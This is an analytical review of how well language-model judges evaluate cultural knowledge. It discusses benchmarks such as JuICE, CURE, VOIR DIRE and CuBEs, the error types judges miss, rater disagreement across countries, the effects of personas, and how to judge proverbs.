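The benchmark also covers language errors. Wrong grammar or vocabulary counts as thin, and an unsuitable tone or level of formality counts as thick. The invented answer that Chinese people "always" address older people by a title contains a specificity error under the benchmark's definitions, because it applies a general norm to everyone.

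The line between thin and thick errors is blurry. For example, the omission in the last row counts as thick, although anyone could check the list against the six religions that Indonesia officially recognises. When people sorted a sample of 191 errors into the categories, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.59. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sorted the rest, agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.56). Differences between individual categories are therefore less certain than the overall difference between thin and thick.

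### How people and models found the errors

The responses in *JuICE* are stories, creative ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Three language models wrote 1,050 of them, in English and in the main language of each country. Another model then corrected the grammar, so that simple mistakes wouldn't take up all the annotators' attention.

In the first stage, two of the 44 native speakers and two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked errors in each response. The native speakers explained each error and rated how serious it was. In the second stage, the other native speaker checked each error that one had found, and both checked each error that a model had found. The researchers kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, or about seven per response.

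People noticed far fewer errors than they later accepted. In the first stage they marked an average of 2.26 per response, compared with 4.85 for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.26 for GPT-5.1. A typical native speaker working alone therefore can't have found more than about a third of the final errors. *JuICE* doesn't report how well one native speaker would score as a judge, but these figures suggest that people would also miss most of the final errors.

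People and the models noticed different errors. Thick errors made up 46.5 percent of the errors that people found, 39.1 percent of those that Gemini found and 24.0 percent of those that GPT-5.1 found. A second native speaker agreed with about 76 percent of the errors that people found, while native speakers agreed with about 89 percent of those that the models found. This gap may exist because thick errors are more debatable or because the models' explanations were more persuasive. Either way, the rule that everyone must agree probably removed some thick errors that a native speaker had good reason to mark.

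The choice of annotators matters too. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older annotators, or a group with more women, might have objected to other details.

### Measuring error detection

The main test asks a judge to mark the exact words that contain an error, without a reference answer. Precision is the share of the judge's marks that match a confirmed error. Recall is the share of confirmed errors that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

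F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a response has ten confirmed errors, and a judge marks eight passages, five of which each match a different error. Precision is 5/8 = 0.63, recall is 5/10 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.56. A judge can't get a high F1 by marking nearly everything or by marking only the most obvious error, because either precision or recall would be low.

Two people rarely mark exactly the same words, so the test counts two marked passages as a match if the number of words marked in both, divided by the number marked in either, is above 0.2. The confirmed jasmine error covers the nine words "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". A judge that marks "harbinger of peace" shares three of the nine words and scores 0.33, which is a match. Marking only "jasmine" scores 0.11, and marking a whole 60-word paragraph that contains the error scores 0.15,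 so both fall short.

The researchers chose an overlap threshold of 0.2 because its results came closest to those of another model, Gemma 4 31B, which compared the explanations to check whether two marks concerned the same problem. The two methods agreed fairly well, with an average F1 of 0.79. But a judge can still get credit for marking the right words for the wrong reason, because overlap doesn't measure reasoning. Stricter thresholds lowered all the scores but mostly kept the judges in the same order.

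### Which errors judges missed

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.50. About half of their marks matched confirmed errors, and they found slightly more than half of those errors. Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer marks, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.36. These results date from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

The measured precision is probably somewhat too low because the list of errors is incomplete. A real problem that a judge marks counts as a false positive if no annotator noticed it or if one of the people checking it disagreed.

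Recall may be too high for some judges, since earlier Gemini and GPT models helped to make the list of errors. When only the errors that people had found are counted, Gemini 3 Flash has the highest recall, at 0.48. The best F1 on this smaller list was 0.26, but that figure is hard to interpret because errors that only models had found count as false alarms when a judge reports them.

Among the six judges with the best F1, recall depended strongly on the kind of error:

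| Kind of error | Lowest and highest recall |
|---|---|
| Explicit language errors (thin) | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation (thick) | 0.25–0.55 |
| Specificity (thick) | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missingness (thick) | 0.19–0.31 |

Missing context may be hardest partly because there are no wrong words to mark. In one story, a football fan in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda, where Korean readers would expect beer. The annotation is on the word "soda", but a judge could reasonably have marked the description of the bar instead.

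A second test reduces the problem of unclear boundaries by asking only whether a given sentence contains an error. Recall on missing context was still only 0.10 to 0.31, so unclear boundaries can't fully explain the low recall.

The sentence test also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85 percent of the sentences correctly but found only 24 percent of the sentences with errors. The published figures imply that about 18 percent of sentences contain an error, so a judge that marked every sentence as error-free would be right about 82 percent of the time.

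Judges did worst on responses about the United States, where 14 models had an average F1 of 0.21, compared with 0.42 for responses in Bengali about Bangladesh. This may be because the American responses had few language errors, so a larger share of their errors were thick. American annotators also agreed with each other least, which makes their list of errors harder for any judge to match. A lack of data about less documented cultures is a less likely reason, since the United States is well documented. The researchers rightly warn against using these scores to compare how well judges understand each country.

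### Norm entailment and claim checking

Before testing the judges, the researchers tried two older scoring methods on the same responses. The first, norm entailment, checks whether an answer implies a documented norm. *CultureBank* (2024) introduced this method with norms collected from social media. For example, one norm is that people in Japan don't tip, and the matching question is which gesture means "thank you" there. GPT-4 then judged whether a model's answer implied the norm.

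Two people compared the models' answers, and their judgments roughly supported the resulting scores, though they made only 50 comparisons per pair of models. They agreed well with each other (κ = 0.87) but found it hard to decide which answer was more culturally aware, partly because they didn't belong to the cultures in question.

*JuICE* includes 210 responses to questions from *CultureBank*. A judge found that 98 of them implied the relevant norm. These still contained 6.08 confirmed errors on average, compared with 8.63 in the others, so the judge's verdicts are somewhat related to quality. The method misses errors because it only checks for one general statement. For example, one response says that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The judge accepted the response as implying a norm about sweet garlic bread, but Korean annotators knew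 of no such desserts.

The second method, claim checking, splits an answer into separate factual claims and looks for evidence for each. Arora and colleagues used this approach on long answers and found more factual errors in answers to culturally specific questions than in answers to general ones. The tool they used, VeriScore, extracts the claims, searches the web for evidence and has a model decide whether the evidence supports them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes how it calculates the score:

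Precision = supported claims / all claims

Recall = supported claims / K, with a maximum of 1

Here K is the number of supported claims in a typical answer on the subject. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, has a precision of 0.8. If K is 16, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Recall in this sense depends on how many correct facts an answer contains, whether or not they are the ones the reader needs.

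*JuICE* changed the first step so that a model extracted the cultural assumptions behind each sentence. If a Bangladeshi character hurries downstairs to a breakfast of paratha and lentil soup, the assumptions include that both are common breakfast foods and that multi-storey houses are common in Bangladesh. Any assumption without support counted as an error.

This worked badly with both sources of evidence. With selected Wikipedia articles, 73 percent of the 15,134 claims were unsupported, mostly because the articles didn't cover such details, and F1 was 0.20. With Google Search, only 20 percent were unsupported, but F1 was even lower, at 0.12. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim where annotators had marked an error. One such claim, that *han* is a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, is true, but the response used the term as if it were specifically about mourning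 the dead.

The test put claim checking at a disadvantage. The method can't find errors of grammar or tone, and the extractor found cultural claims in only 30 percent of the sentences, so the rest could never be flagged. Stories also contain many details that are unlikely to appear in any article a search could find. Claim checking should suit CARE's entity questions much better, since a search can easily confirm facts such as which province a rice wine comes from.

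### Adding definitions and examples to the prompt

The basic prompt in *JuICE* refers only to "cultural or linguistic errors", so a judge might miss thick errors because the prompt doesn't specify that they count. To test this, the researchers gave Gemma 4 31B definitions of the error categories, examples of marked errors, or both. They ran each version four times, with different wording each time.

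| Addition to the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Examples of thin errors only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
| Definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| Examples of all categories | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| Definitions and examples of all categories | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

With both additions, recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. Examples of thin errors alone lowered recall in four of the five thick categories. A judge prompt whose examples all show factual mistakes could therefore make the judge slightly worse at detecting an unsuitable tone or connotation.

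But F1 rose by only 0.01, which is less than it usually varies between runs. The full prompt mainly made the judge mark errors more often. For every 1,000 confirmed errors, the judge found roughly 45 more but also added about 125 marks that matched no confirmed error.

The prompt had a similar effect on two stronger judges, though the researchers ran each version only once. Across the three prompts with definitions or full examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall for thick cultural errors rose by an average of 12 points, but its F1 fell by an average of 0.009.

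Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the marks are used. If native speakers review them, extra false alarms take some time, while a missed error may never be found. If a program subtracts a point for every mark, the false alarms could cancel out the benefit.

### A judge of Igbo cultural knowledge

Judges that score whole answers have a related problem, as Uzor and colleagues found with questions about Igbo culture. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored explanations by seven other models from 0 to 2 on four criteria, and an Igbo linguist scored the same 1,238 responses. The judge was much more generous than the linguist about how well answers suited the situation. Results on the other three criteria varied widely:

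| Criterion | Weighted κ | Spearman | Same score | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.83 | 0.89 | 90.9% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Factual fidelity | 0.11 | 0.28 | 59.8% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Cultural richness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 59.9% | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The judge assessed fluency almost as the linguist did, but it couldn't assess whether an explanation was true to Igbo culture. This makes sense, because most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's own explanations weren't fully correct. The paper doesn't include the judge's prompt, so it's unclear whether the judge had the correct answer to compare with.

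The very low κ for fidelity makes the problem look worse than it is, because hardly any responses earned fidelity points. The linguist's average implies a total of about 67 points, so only 34 to 67 of the 1,238 responses can have earned any.

A hypothetical judge that accepts 80 percent of accurate answers and 30 percent of inaccurate ones has a κ of 0.50 when half the answers are accurate. When only 4 percent are accurate, its κ falls to about 0.11, even though its acceptance rates for accurate and inaccurate answers are the same. The Igbo result could therefore come from a judge that would do moderately well on a more balanced set of answers.

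This doesn't make its fidelity scores usable on the actual set. A judge that gave every response zero would have matched the linguist's score at least 94 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent for Gemini. The same figures imply that the linguist gave no fidelity points to at least 86 percent of the responses that received some from Gemini.

The scores also distorted comparisons between models. Gemini gave GPT-OSS 120B an average of 1.11 for fidelity and GPT-4o mini 0.67, while the linguist scored them almost equally, at 0.07 and 0.06.

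However, the linguist's scores are uncertain, because nobody else scored the responses and the guidelines said to choose the lower score when in doubt. The linguist also gave every response the same score for fidelity and richness, so the low agreement on richness mostly repeats the fidelity result. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that an answer can't be culturally rich if it rests on a mistake, but the rubric awards one point for "basic or vague cultural detail", which an inaccurate answer could contain.

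### The CURE audit

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, report much better results. Ten models explained whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture or gave advice about a situation, and GPT-5 scored the explanations. Three trained annotators then rated 400 of them, 100 for each of four measures:

- **Coverage:** whether the explanation includes every essential part of the norm
- **Specificity:** whether it fits the particular group, such as a region or religion
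- **Connotation:** whether it explains what a symbol means in the culture
- **Coherence:** whether it connects the person, the situation and the norm

GPT-5's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 to 0.81. Each measure had only 100 responses, so where the measured correlation was 0.72, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.80. The annotators agreed with each other reasonably well (α = 0.65 to 0.79), but least on specificity. The judge's agreement with people on whether the overall answer was correct (κ = 0.79) was close to the agreement among the people themselves (κ = 0.82).

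The judge and the annotators still disagreed strongly on 78 of the 400 responses. In 38 percent of these, the difficulty was a fine distinction between groups, and in 32 percent it was a conflict between norms. In another 24 percent, GPT-5 had confused length with coherence. When Vo and Koyejo adjusted the coherence scores for length, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.81. They don't mention testing the adjustment on new responses, where the gain may be smaller.

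Although these measures are meant to capture thick understanding, the judge's task is easier than in *JuICE*. For coverage and specificity, its prompt contains the norm that the explanation should express, so the judge doesn't need to know the norm. It also never has to find an error that nobody has described. The three annotators used the same rubrics, and they can hardly have first-hand knowledge of all 75 countries in the coverage questions alone. The audit is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can compare an explanation with a written norm, but much weaker evidence of what it would notice without one.

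CARE's judge is in a similar position because it has a reference answer. If the reference lists white, pink and blue as other colors a bride may wear, the judge can detect that an answer mentioning only red omits them. Detecting missing context, the hardest kind of error in *JuICE*, then becomes a fairly simple comparison. But this only works for context that the reference includes, and a short reference can't list everything a local reader would find odd.

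### Ranking answers well while missing most errors

A judge with low recall for single errors can still have high correlations for whole answers, because it may still find more errors in a bad answer than in a good one.

Suppose a judge finds each error with probability p, regardless of its kind, and has no false alarms. If answers contain m errors on average, with a standard deviation of s, the correlation between the number of errors found and the true number is:

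r = 1 / √[1 + (1 − p)m / (ps²)]

If answers contain seven errors on average, about as many as in *JuICE*, and a judge finds 40 percent of them, the correlation between its error count and the true count depends on how much the answers vary in quality. The correlation is 0.84 when the standard deviation is five errors and 0.53 when it is two. So a judge can miss 60 percent of errors, and its count can still correlate with the true count as well as GPT-5 did with the annotators in CURE, as long as the answers vary enough.

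*JuICE* shows that a judge doesn't miss all kinds of errors equally, which can bias comparisons between models. Suppose two models each make ten errors per answer, eight thin and two thick for the first model, two thin and eight thick for the second. A judge that finds 60 percent of thin errors and 30 percent of thick ones will find an average of 5.4 errors per answer for the first model and 3.6 for the second. It will rate the second model clearly higher, although native speakers would find as many errors in both. Averaging over more answers wouldn't remove this bias, because the judge would still miss more of the second model's errors.

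This could matter more as models improve. If newer models make fewer grammatical and factual mistakes, a larger share of their remaining errors will be thick, and judges' scores may show more progress than local readers would notice. A judge that misses thick errors also gives poor feedback for correcting an answer, even when it ranks answers well.

Neither *JuICE* nor CURE compares whole-answer scores with error detection on the same responses. This would be fairly easy with the *JuICE* responses, because annotators have already marked the errors and rated how serious many of them are. Researchers could have a judge and native speakers score each response from 1 to 10, then measure how much each thin and each thick error lowers the two sets of scores. If native speakers took off two points for a mistaken connotation and the judge took off none, the judge's rankings would favour models that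 write fluently but get connotations wrong.

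## Which culture's norms the judge applies

How well a judge's scores match people's ratings depends on who those people are. A judge that has learned one country's idea of an appetising meal or a suitable outfit will agree with raters from that country and disagree with raters from another, even if each group's ratings are consistent. A validation study with only one group of raters can't detect this.

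### Two groups who rate the same images differently

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure the problem, VOIR DIRE, named after the questioning of potential jurors about their biases. It contains 626 AI-generated images of food, clothing, buildings or symbols, half of them American and half Chinese. Each image is paired with a question asking for an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5, such as how good a dish looks. Convenience-store food is a typical source of disagreement, because many Americans associate it with low quality, while many people in mainland China associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

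Five American and five Chinese raters scored the images. Raters within each group agreed well (α = 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese), but the two groups' ratings correlated at −0.12. The groups' ratings differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 for Chinese food. Both groups recognised which culture an image showed, so unfamiliarity with the content doesn't explain the gap.

Six models, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones, then judged the same images. The table shows how far their scores were from each group's ratings on average, and how far apart the two groups' ratings were.

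| Images | Judges and American raters | Judges and Chinese raters | American and Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

Over all the images, the judges were closer to the Chinese raters (1.03 points away) than to the Americans (1.37).

### Generous scores can look like a cultural preference

Lee and colleagues attribute this to two faults. First, the judges use too little of the scale. They gave a 1 or 2 only 6 to 16 percent of the time, depending on the model. Even on the 213 images that the Americans rated 2 or lower, no judge went that low more than 24 percent of the time. Second, the judges lean towards one culture's norms, which Lee and colleagues say they still do after the first fault is partly corrected.

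A lenient judge can easily appear to favor one culture's norms. If American raters give a convenience-store meal 2 points and Chinese raters give it 4, a judge that rarely scores below 3 will usually land closer to the Chinese raters, regardless of what it has learned about convenience stores. If the American raters had given the higher scores, the same judge would usually have landed closer to them.

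The results mostly fit this explanation. The published averages imply that the American raters scored American images at least 0.9 points higher than the Chinese raters did, and that the Chinese raters scored Chinese images at least 1.7 points higher than the American raters did. For both sets of images, the judges' scores were closer to those of the group that rated the images higher.

Lee and colleagues point out that the judges' lean grew with the gap between the two groups' ratings, with a correlation of 0.72 in size. They reasonably take this as evidence that the lean isn't random noise, but it doesn't show a cultural preference, because a judge that gave every image a 5 would produce a perfect correlation.

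A small check with 60 real photographs supports the same conclusion. The judges leaned towards the Chinese raters by 0.18 points on Chinese photographs and towards the American raters by 0.39 points on American ones. A general preference for Chinese norms would not produce the second result.

There is some evidence that the judges really leaned toward Chinese taste. Every judge's scores correlated better with the Chinese ratings than with the American ones, and scoring everything a point too high would not change a correlation. But scores bunched at the top can weaken the correlation with a group that often gives low scores, as the Americans did. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that these judges scored disliked images too high, and weaker evidence that they had adopted Chinese taste. Even the best judge reached a weighted κ of only 0.27 with the group it matched better, so none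 of them was a good substitute for either group.

The 39 images that both groups rated 2 or lower would be useful for separating the two faults. A high score from the judge on one of these images can't come from favoring one culture's norms, because both groups disliked the image.

The benchmark covers only images and two countries, and its raters were aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures. The researchers chose items on which the two groups were likely to differ and dropped others, such as a cup of instant noodles, that both groups rated alike. The correlation of −0.12 therefore doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. The judges had to reply with a single digit, without a rubric, a reference answer or room for comments. CARE's judge has all three, and it uses the ends of the scale more than people do, so compressed scoring may be much less of a problem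 there.

### What changed the judges' scores

Lee and colleagues tried several ways of bringing the judges' ratings closer to those of one group. The most effective was a persona, an instruction to respond as a typical American or a typical Chinese person. When the persona matched the culture in the image, the judges' ratings differed from those of that culture's raters by 0.81 points on average, compared with 1.09 when it didn't match.

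Personas had a limited effect on the hardest cases. On a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' view) to +1 (the American raters' view), the judges averaged −0.35 on Chinese images over all ten versions of the prompt and −0.20 with an American persona. For a meal that Chinese raters give 4 and Americans give 2, these averages correspond to ratings of about 3.35 and 3.20. Only one judge, Llama 4 Scout, crossed the midpoint.

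A more detailed persona, with an age range and favourite social media platforms, made almost no difference. Neither did writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English.

The researchers also showed the judges five example images with ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5. The share of 1s and 2s on Chinese images stayed at 11 to 13 percent, even though the examples included both scores, and the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The judges' scores moved slightly further from the Americans' scores, even when Americans had rated the examples. The examples also cancelled about half of the American persona's effect. It's unclear why, but this is a good reason to test examples before adding them to a judge prompt, instead of assuming that they will pull the scores towards those of the people who rated them.

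### Personas and stereotypes

A persona can also move a judge's ratings in the wrong direction. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how polite emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were, then compared these ratings with those of different demographic groups. Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best.

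Adding a persona had almost no effect on average in the 12 models trained to follow instructions, the kind researchers normally use as judges. But the match with human raters improved for some groups and worsened for others. In ratings of offensiveness, asking a model to answer as a Black rater lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The next table shows how much a group's ratings differed from the average rater's and how much the persona changed the models' ratings, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

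| Rating | Persona | Real difference | Change due to the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated how easily Black raters take offence. They also rated as if women took offence more easily than average, though the female raters were barely more easily offended. On politeness, the Asian persona shifted the ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that personas make models reproduce a stereotype of the group instead of its actual judgments.

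A persona can bring a model's ratings closer to people's without reflecting how the group differs, so better agreement alone doesn't show that the persona works. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), and most personas improved agreement by raising the ratings. Only 5 of 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

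If giving the judge a Chinese persona improves its agreement with Chinese raters, researchers can check whether the persona's nationality matters by repeating the test with a Brazilian or German persona. If those personas help just as much, the Chinese persona has probably corrected a general error in the scores and added nothing specific to China.

These results come from English texts and broad demographic categories, so they may not carry over to national cultures. But older evidence also suggests that prompts do little to change whose views a model reflects. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. The reward models consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others', and prompts written to steer them didn't change this. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education,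 almost the opposite of the college-educated default that Occhipinti and colleagues found. Which group a judge matches by default seems to depend on the model and the task, so researchers need to measure it for their own judge.

### A judge's country of origin

The evidence for choosing a Chinese model to judge answers about China is weak. In VOIR DIRE, models from Chinese companies leaned towards the Chinese raters by only about 0.1 points more than American models did, and the correlations did not differ significantly. A Chinese model, GLM-5, matched American raters most closely on American images, differing from them by 0.59 points.

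*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries on two surveys of values. All twenty models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese, and a Chinese prompt or persona changed this only slightly. This seems to contradict the Chinese lean in VOIR DIRE, but the models there scored images instead of giving their own opinions. Much of that lean also seems to come from generous scoring, which would not affect a survey of values in the same way.

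A panel with judges from both countries, like the one Karinshak and colleagues used, therefore doesn't guarantee that both countries' norms are represented.

### Raters in twelve countries

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared judges with raters from a much wider range of countries on how AI systems behave, including whether they stereotype people or encourage delusions. Sixty people, five from each of 12 countries, read short scenarios and rated whether the AI showed the behaviour, partly showed it or didn't. In one scenario, the AI expresses doubt about a Filipino folk explanation for an illness but helps the user keep a record for a doctor, and the raters decided whether this help supports the belief.

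The 1,860 labels address 11 underlying questions, such as whether presenting both sides always makes an answer balanced. The majority label was the same in all 12 countries for only one question, and different countries gave opposite labels for four. For example, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about implied stereotypes than raters elsewhere.

These differences may overstate the role of culture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote separate scenarios for each country, so raters in Nigeria and France were not judging the same text. Each country also contributed only about 14 labels per question. If 60 percent of people in every country would say yes to a question and the rest would say no, twelve groups that each gave 15 independent labels would all have the same majority only about 6 percent of the time.

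Four models judged the same scenarios, and Ayad and colleagues compared the models' labels with the majority label in each country. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest weighted κ, at 0.633, and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash had nearly the same, at 0.631. Gemini's labels matched the majority 67.7 percent of the time.

The judges agreed most with people in the countries where people agreed most with each other. The weighted κ between raters was 0.543 in Nigeria, 0.154 in the United Kingdom and 0.103 in France. A judge's low agreement with French raters is poor evidence that it misunderstands France, because French raters hardly agreed with each other either. The judges' 0.63 isn't comparable with the raters' overall 0.28, because the judges were compared with majority labels, which remove much of the disagreement between individuals. A fair test would compare each rater with the majority of the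 others.

Ayad and colleagues also found that the judges' labels varied less between countries than people's did, as if the judges applied one common view everywhere. Some of the extra variation among people must be due to chance, because the groups were small. But a larger study of everyday norms suggests that models do underestimate such differences.

### Whether models know how norms differ

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing or kissing, are in 10 situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations.

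Two correlations measure a model's accuracy. One compares behaviours within a society and shows whether the model identifies which behaviours are more acceptable there. The other compares societies' ratings of the same behaviour and shows whether the model identifies where it is more acceptable.

| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation between societies | Estimated spread between societies, relative to the survey |
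|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and their estimates often failed to show which societies were stricter. They were much more accurate within a society, mainly because many norms are similar everywhere. For example, a model that rates laughing at a funeral as inappropriate will be right in most countries, even without country-specific information.

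A judge validated against Japanese raters could agree closely with them about manners while applying norms common to most of the world. To check for this, researchers could change the country named in the prompt and score the same answers again. If the scores agree with the Japanese raters just as well when the prompt names Mexico, the judge isn't using much knowledge about Japan. The test set would need enough questions on which Japan and Mexico differ.

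Accuracy on differences between societies varied a lot by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking and 0.11 for reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar. If so, a judge may correctly identify which countries disapprove of kissing in public but miss differences that people write about less explicitly, such as when it is rude to use a phone.

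All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. A judge with this error would tend to favour answers that warn visitors against harmless behaviour. The scores in VOIR DIRE were too generous instead, so whether a judge is too strict or too generous probably depends on the task as well as the model.

When the prompt didn't name a society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. When these default estimates were compared with the survey answers from 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest. So the models seem to default to their own, somewhat inaccurate, idea of American norms.

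In a test with 16 societies, prompts in the local language helped a little, raising the correlation between societies by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models, whether prompted in English or Arabic, could identify how norms differ between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. CARE reports a single average for Arab culture, which can hide such differences, and a judge that can't tell the two countries apart won't reveal them.

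About 70 percent of the survey's participants were students, and the samples weren't nationally representative. To test the effect of this skew towards students, the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings instead, but its accuracy barely improved. A more basic limitation is that the models estimated survey results and didn't grade answers, so the results matter most for judges with no reference answer or only a short one.

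### Choosing whose norms count

A researcher has three main ways to choose whose norms the scores should reflect: use a separate group of raters for each culture, name a target culture in the prompt, or average over all raters.

A judge's agreement with human raters is most informative when reported separately for each group. Lee and colleagues recommend this, and they recommend treating the difference between groups as a property of the judge. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), the same judges correlated strongly with Luo raters but had no significant correlation with amaXhosa raters. An average over communities would have hidden this difference. Guo and colleagues could likewise have reported GPT-4o's correlation with CARE's Chinese, Arab and Japanese raters separately.

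The main drawback of using raters from each culture is cost, because every additional culture needs its own group, and five people per country are too few to settle a disputed question. Researchers also have to decide who belongs to each group. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, recommend using the country where a rater was born or has lived longest, since the rater may have moved to their current country recently. They consider nationality less reliable because raters with several passports may report whichever one pays the most.

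Naming the target culture in the prompt is easy and often necessary. The right way to address an elder depends on the country, and if the prompt doesn't name one, the judge may default to its version of American norms. But naming the culture helps only as far as the model has learned that culture's norms, and it has learned fairly little about many everyday ones. The exact wording doesn't seem to matter much. Eriksson and colleagues got similar results when they asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a country and when they asked how people there would rate it.

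Stating the norm and its exceptions in the prompt is probably better than asking the judge to imagine being from the country. This gives the judge the missing knowledge and avoids inviting a stereotype. Vo and Koyejo's judge, which agreed well with human raters, used written norms. Someone from the culture still has to check the norms, because the judge will follow an outdated or one-sided norm just as closely as an accurate one.

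A pooled average gives one stable number. It makes sense when groups mostly agree, or when a company has to choose one behaviour for all its users. In the second case, the weights should reflect the users rather than whoever was easiest to recruit. Saakyan and colleagues describe a dataset in which 97 percent of the raters came from a single cultural zone, so the average is essentially that zone's view.

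When groups disagree about an answer, the average score may not match any group's view. Suppose raters in one country give an answer 8 points and raters in another give it 4. The average is 6, so a judge that scores the answer 6 looks more accurate than one that scores it 8, even though 8 matches the first country's score and 6 is two points away from both.

A majority vote can also hide a group's objection. Saakyan and colleagues examined datasets of potentially harmful content and sorted raters into four groups by their countries' values, such as how traditional or secular they are. None of the 8 raters from one group found an angry comment about the Catholic Church harmful, but all 5 from another group did. Because only 5 of the 13 objected, a majority vote would label the comment harmless. In most of the datasets, roughly 10 percent of items were probably harmful in the view of exactly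 one group. The share was about 3 percent with a stricter threshold, so the figure is uncertain, and it may differ for questions about manners.

Models can help stretch a limited budget, though less than one might hope. Saakyan and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably predict how each group would vote. A model trained to flag items on which groups disagree reached an F1 of 0.72, but flagging every item would have given about 0.67. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats ratings from judges with personas as useful but biased substitutes for human ratings, and combines the two to estimate what a target population thinks. This is more sensible than replacing human raters with personas, but it still requires ratings from real people.

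For a dataset like CARE, where most questions concern one country, the best default is to name that country in the prompt, supply a reference answer checked by its residents, and validate the judge against raters from the same country. If the raters also record the region where they grew up, researchers can check whether the judge's scores agree more with raters from one region, which grouping raters only by country would hide.

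## Judging proverbs, slang and literature, and answers in different languages

A judge model with little knowledge of a country's manners can often rely on norms that hold almost everywhere. It has no similar fallback for proverbs, because readers often can't work out a proverb's conventional meaning from its words. Many native speakers don't know the meaning either, which makes it harder to check the judge.

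### One proverb and three answers

One literacy question in CARE's annotation guide is about the Chinese saying "不塞不流,不止不行", roughly "without blocking there is no flow, without stopping there is no movement". According to the reference answer, the saying refers to blocking Buddhism and Taoism so that Confucianism can prevail. As a metaphor, it means people have to destroy what is old and wrong before they can build what is new and correct.

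Here are three made-up candidate answers:

- **Literal:** "Water doesn't flow unless something blocks it, and people don't move unless they stop."
- **Conventional:** "People have to get rid of old, wrong ideas before better ones can take hold."
- **Invented:** "This farmers' saying teaches patience. Farmers who close the sluice gates in spring have water in summer, and people who rest before a great effort achieve more."

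The second answer is right, but a judge that didn't know the saying might well prefer the third. The third answer is the most detailed, its story fits the words of the saying, and CARE's literacy prompt rewards insightful interpretation. The judge of Igbo explanations had this weakness, since it assessed fluency well but fidelity badly.

With the reference answer, the judge can easily reject the invention. It's less clear how many points the literal answer should get, because it conveys the words fairly well but leaves out what the saying means. Two native Spanish speakers seemed to disagree about similar cases in *CLIX* (2025), a study of idiom explanations for language learners. They rated explanations that began with a literal reading and ended with a figurative one, and only one rater seemed to take points off for the literal part. A rubric should therefore specify whether a literal reading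 is acceptable when the conventional meaning follows.

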